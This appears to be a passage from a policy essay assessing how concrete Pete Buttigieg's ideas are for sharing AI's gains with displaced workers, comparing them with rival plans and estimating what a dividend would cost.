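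His example also goes further than Autor's argument. The retrained workers had an income and a job but still missed their old occupation and the standing that came with it, so neither cash nor other work would have been enough. Of Buttigieg's ideas, the shorter week comes closest to addressing this, because it could let more people stay in the occupations they identify with, but he has not said how to bring it about. It would do less for a 22-year-old who has never had an occupation. A dividend could support her while she looked for one, but she would still need an employer willing to hire a beginner, and he has not proposed anything to make employers more willing.

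## How concrete are his proposals?

A politician can favour a dividend or a shorter working week without committing to much. A proposal is concrete when someone could draft it as a law and estimate its cost. To allow that, it must specify what instrument the government would use, who would benefit, how much they would get, who would pay, and what would trigger the policy. Extended Benefits, the federal top-up to unemployment insurance, specifies all five. Once a state's unemployment is high enough, it uses taxes on employers to fund weekly payments, for a fixed number of weeks, to people who have used up their ordinary benefits.

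Buttigieg's three main ideas for sharing the gains from AI leave most of these questions open.

| | Instrument | Who benefits | How much | Who pays | What sets it in motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dividend** | A payment to individuals | Partly specified: the public, as investors in the technology | Not specified | Partly specified: the value of AI, with no tax or shareholding named | Not specified |
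| **Scaling response** | Not specified | Partly specified: people whom AI disrupts | Partly specified: more as disruption grows, with no amounts | Partly specified: the wealth AI creates, with no tax named | Partly specified: the level of disruption, with no measure or threshold |
| **Shorter work week** | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The shorter week is the least concrete of the three proposals because it is an outcome he hopes for rather than a policy. The other two could each supply some of what the other lacks. Although Buttigieg has not combined them, together they would provide a payment that is funded by the wealth AI creates and grows as AI displaces more people.

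As of early December 2026, he still does not appear to have published a plan for displaced workers, given a speech setting one out, or endorsed a bill on the subject. He gave a radio interview to The Breakfast Club in September, but its title, *Pete Buttigieg Talks U.S. Economic Crisis; Leadership, AI Regulation, Reforming Government* (2026), mentions AI only in connection with regulation.

### Plans that others have written

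Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act is the rival plan closest to a full version of Buttigieg's dividend. According to the bill's summary, AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. A government-owned investment fund would hold the shares and pay each person about $1,000 a year. The tax would give the public the ownership that Alaska had from the start and that Buttigieg's version lacks. Payments would depend on the fund's returns, so nobody would have to prove that AI had displaced them. Buttigieg would probably find the plan too drastic, since he told *All-In* that even a 5% wealth tax on billionaires sounded further than he would go.

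Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would spend the money on workers directly. His "AI for America" roadmap proposed an AI Horizon Fund that the industry would pay for, and in September 2026 he put the idea into a bill. Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) said it would fund job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said the policies would help workers "from those just starting out to those displaced mid-career". If she is right, the bill would help the 22-year-old looking for a first job, whom Buttigieg's ideas help least.

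In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, warned of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression and called for a mass government employment programme funded by a tax on AI. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described a bill along these lines, which would put an excise tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. If AI caused mass unemployment, the revenue would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

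One advantage of a token tax over a tax on profits is that it brings in money whenever people use AI, even if the developer is making a loss. But it also falls equally on a firm that uses AI to replace its junior staff and one that uses it to train them. Like Extended Benefits, a programme that starts only when there is mass unemployment would not yet help graduates who can't find a first job.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its own ideas in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that they included a four-day week, retraining, a public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital. AI companies would help finance the fund, which would also own shares in other firms that adopt the technology. These ideas overlap with much of what Buttigieg has said but are more detailed. OpenAI specified the length of the working week and listed possible taxes on capital gains at the top, corporate income,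 sustained returns from AI, and automated labour. But it gave no rates and suggested only that policymakers "could" rely more on these taxes, so the list is not yet a plan. OpenAI also has an interest in how governments tax AI, so its support for a tax in principle is little guide to what rate it would accept.

The plan most like Buttigieg's two ideas combined comes from Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress when he announced it. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes his team describing a payment that "kicks in if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". According to crypto.news, the money would come from taxes on AI use, shares in the big AI companies, and changes to the tax treatment of labour and capital. Bores would still have to define "meaningfully", but he has named a policy instrument, several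 sources of money and a condition for starting, which is more than Buttigieg has done.

Buttigieg does not appear to have endorsed any of these plans.

### What $1,000 a year would replace

The United States has about 340 million people, so paying each of them $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion, which is most of what the federal corporate income tax raised in 2025. A fund that pays out 5% of its value each year would need $6.8 trillion to cover those payments. If Sanders's tax gave the public half of every company it applied to, those companies would have to be worth a combined $13.6 trillion. Many AI developers lose money and pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares every year to make the payments, and it could keep doing so only if the remaining shares rose in value.

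A typical full-time worker in the United States earns a little over $60,000 a year, so $1,000 would replace less than 2% of a lost year's wages. A family of four would get $4,000, which would be welcome but still far less than one worker's pay. Paying everyone $30,000, half a typical wage, would take a fund of $204 trillion, more than six times what the American economy produces in a year. For the foreseeable future, a universal dividend would give people a small share of AI's profits but would not replace the income from a job.

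The same $340 billion would provide much larger payments if it went only to people who had lost work. Losing half of the entry-level jobs in exposed occupations would displace fewer than five million people. Dividing $340 billion among five million people would give each $68,000, more than the typical wage, while dividing it among 25 million would give each $13,600.

Who benefits matters at least as much as the size of the fund, and Buttigieg's remarks support two different answers. If taxpayers deserve a dividend because they invested in the technology, it should go to all of them. If the purpose is to cushion people against disruption, most of the money should go to those who lose work. The second approach would cost far less to replace each lost wage, but an official would have to decide whom AI had displaced. That is difficult for an accountant laid off by a firm that was already struggling,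 and nearly impossible for a graduate who hasn't found a first job.

### The charge of vagueness

In his June 2025 essay, Buttigieg wrote that AI would demand "at least as much economic and political imagination" as the Great Depression, the Second World War or the arrival of electricity and the internet. The response to the Depression included Social Security and unemployment insurance, which had rules for who qualified and who paid. Seventeen months later, he has not said in any detail which workers displaced by AI would qualify for help or who would pay for it.

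AI's effect on jobs never came up in Buttigieg's 91-minute interview with Kara Swisher in September 2025. The event was about the state of American democracy, and Swisher did not ask him about it. Ford School of Public Policy's *Swisher Hosts Pete Buttigieg for Live Podcast Appearance* (2025) lists free speech, gerrymandering, the 2024 presidential race and future elections among the topics. In the Ford School transcript, his answers about where to begin reform concern elections and money in politics. The interview is some evidence of where his attention was, but it would be unfair to conclude from it that he had lost interest in AI and jobs.

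He may also think that political reform has to come first. Asked in 2026 for the most important issue facing Americans, he told the Harvard Political Review that people feel economic problems most directly, but that government's ability to respond and deliver good policies "unlocks all of the others". This is a coherent reason to start with elections, but it is hard to reconcile with his own timetable. He expects AI to disrupt work by about 2028 or 2029, and changing how America draws its districts and funds its campaigns could take a decade or more.

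His defenders could reply that he holds no office, so he cannot introduce a bill or ask government economists to cost one. He told the Harvard Political Review that the best thing he could do in 2026 was to help campaigns and causes he believed in. This excuses him from producing a bill, but not from giving an outline or backing someone else's. Gina Raimondo, who served with him in Biden's Cabinet and has also left office, publicly supported Kelly's bill. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which Litan wrote at a think tank, gives details and costs for a new kind of insurance for workers. In 2019, when Buttigieg was only the mayor of a medium-sized city, he himself published a labour plan with a target for union membership. He may have good political reasons to wait, since opponents can attack a number more easily than a principle, but those reasons don't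 justify his vagueness.

A better reply is that nobody knows how many jobs AI will displace, so fixing the size of a programme now could waste a great deal of money or leave millions of people without enough help. But this uncertainty affects some of the five questions much more than others. A government can decide who should qualify and which tax should fund the programme without knowing how many people will need help. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today. A lack of options is also a weaker excuse than it was in 2025. Brookings described the change by June 2026 as one "from no policy ideas to many".

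The best defence of Buttigieg's proposal is that a rule that scales help to the damage can be sound before anyone sets its numbers. People can reasonably agree on the rule and argue later about whether help should replace 50% or 70% of lost pay. Calling the proposal vague is therefore partly unfair, because an exact dollar figure in 2026 would have been close to a guess.

However, the rule needs a trigger, and people who accept the rule could still disagree about whether the emergency has begun. Suppose two senators both accept Buttigieg's principle that help should scale with disruption. One measures disruption by the national unemployment rate and would start payments at 6%. The other measures it by how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind and would start at 15%. With unemployment at 4.0%, the first senator's programme would be paying nothing in late 2026.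 The second senator's would already be running, because Brynjolfsson and his colleagues put the gap at 19% in June.

The trigger also has to be hard to manipulate and quick to respond. A count of layoffs that companies blame on AI would be easy to manipulate, since an employer could give another reason. Hiring data would capture more of the harm to beginners, but youth hiring can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, as it seems to have done in Canada. A government might reasonably accept some false alarms, on the grounds that a young person who can't find work needs help whatever the cause, but this would turn a response to AI into a broader and more expensive programme for youth unemployment.

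The rule also needs a source of money because its cost would rise with the number of displaced workers. If it paid each one $30,000 a year, it would cost $30 billion for one million people and $300 billion for ten million. If Congress had to vote on the extra $270 billion when the losses came, the response would no longer be automatic, and legislators would be arguing again in the middle of the crisis. Buttigieg dealt with this kind of constraint as mayor. He told Reason that he had a budget of about $300 million and couldn't print money, so doing more of one thing meant doing less of another or finding a cheaper way.

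The federal government can borrow more freely than South Bend could. Borrowing would be sensible for a short shock, but it is a poor way to support workers whose jobs never come back. Bores compares his dividend to fire insurance, and insurers collect premiums before the fire. A scaling response built the same way would tax AI at a low rate from the beginning and save the money until the trigger was met. Congress would have to pass that tax while unemployment was still low, when voters have the least reason to demand it.
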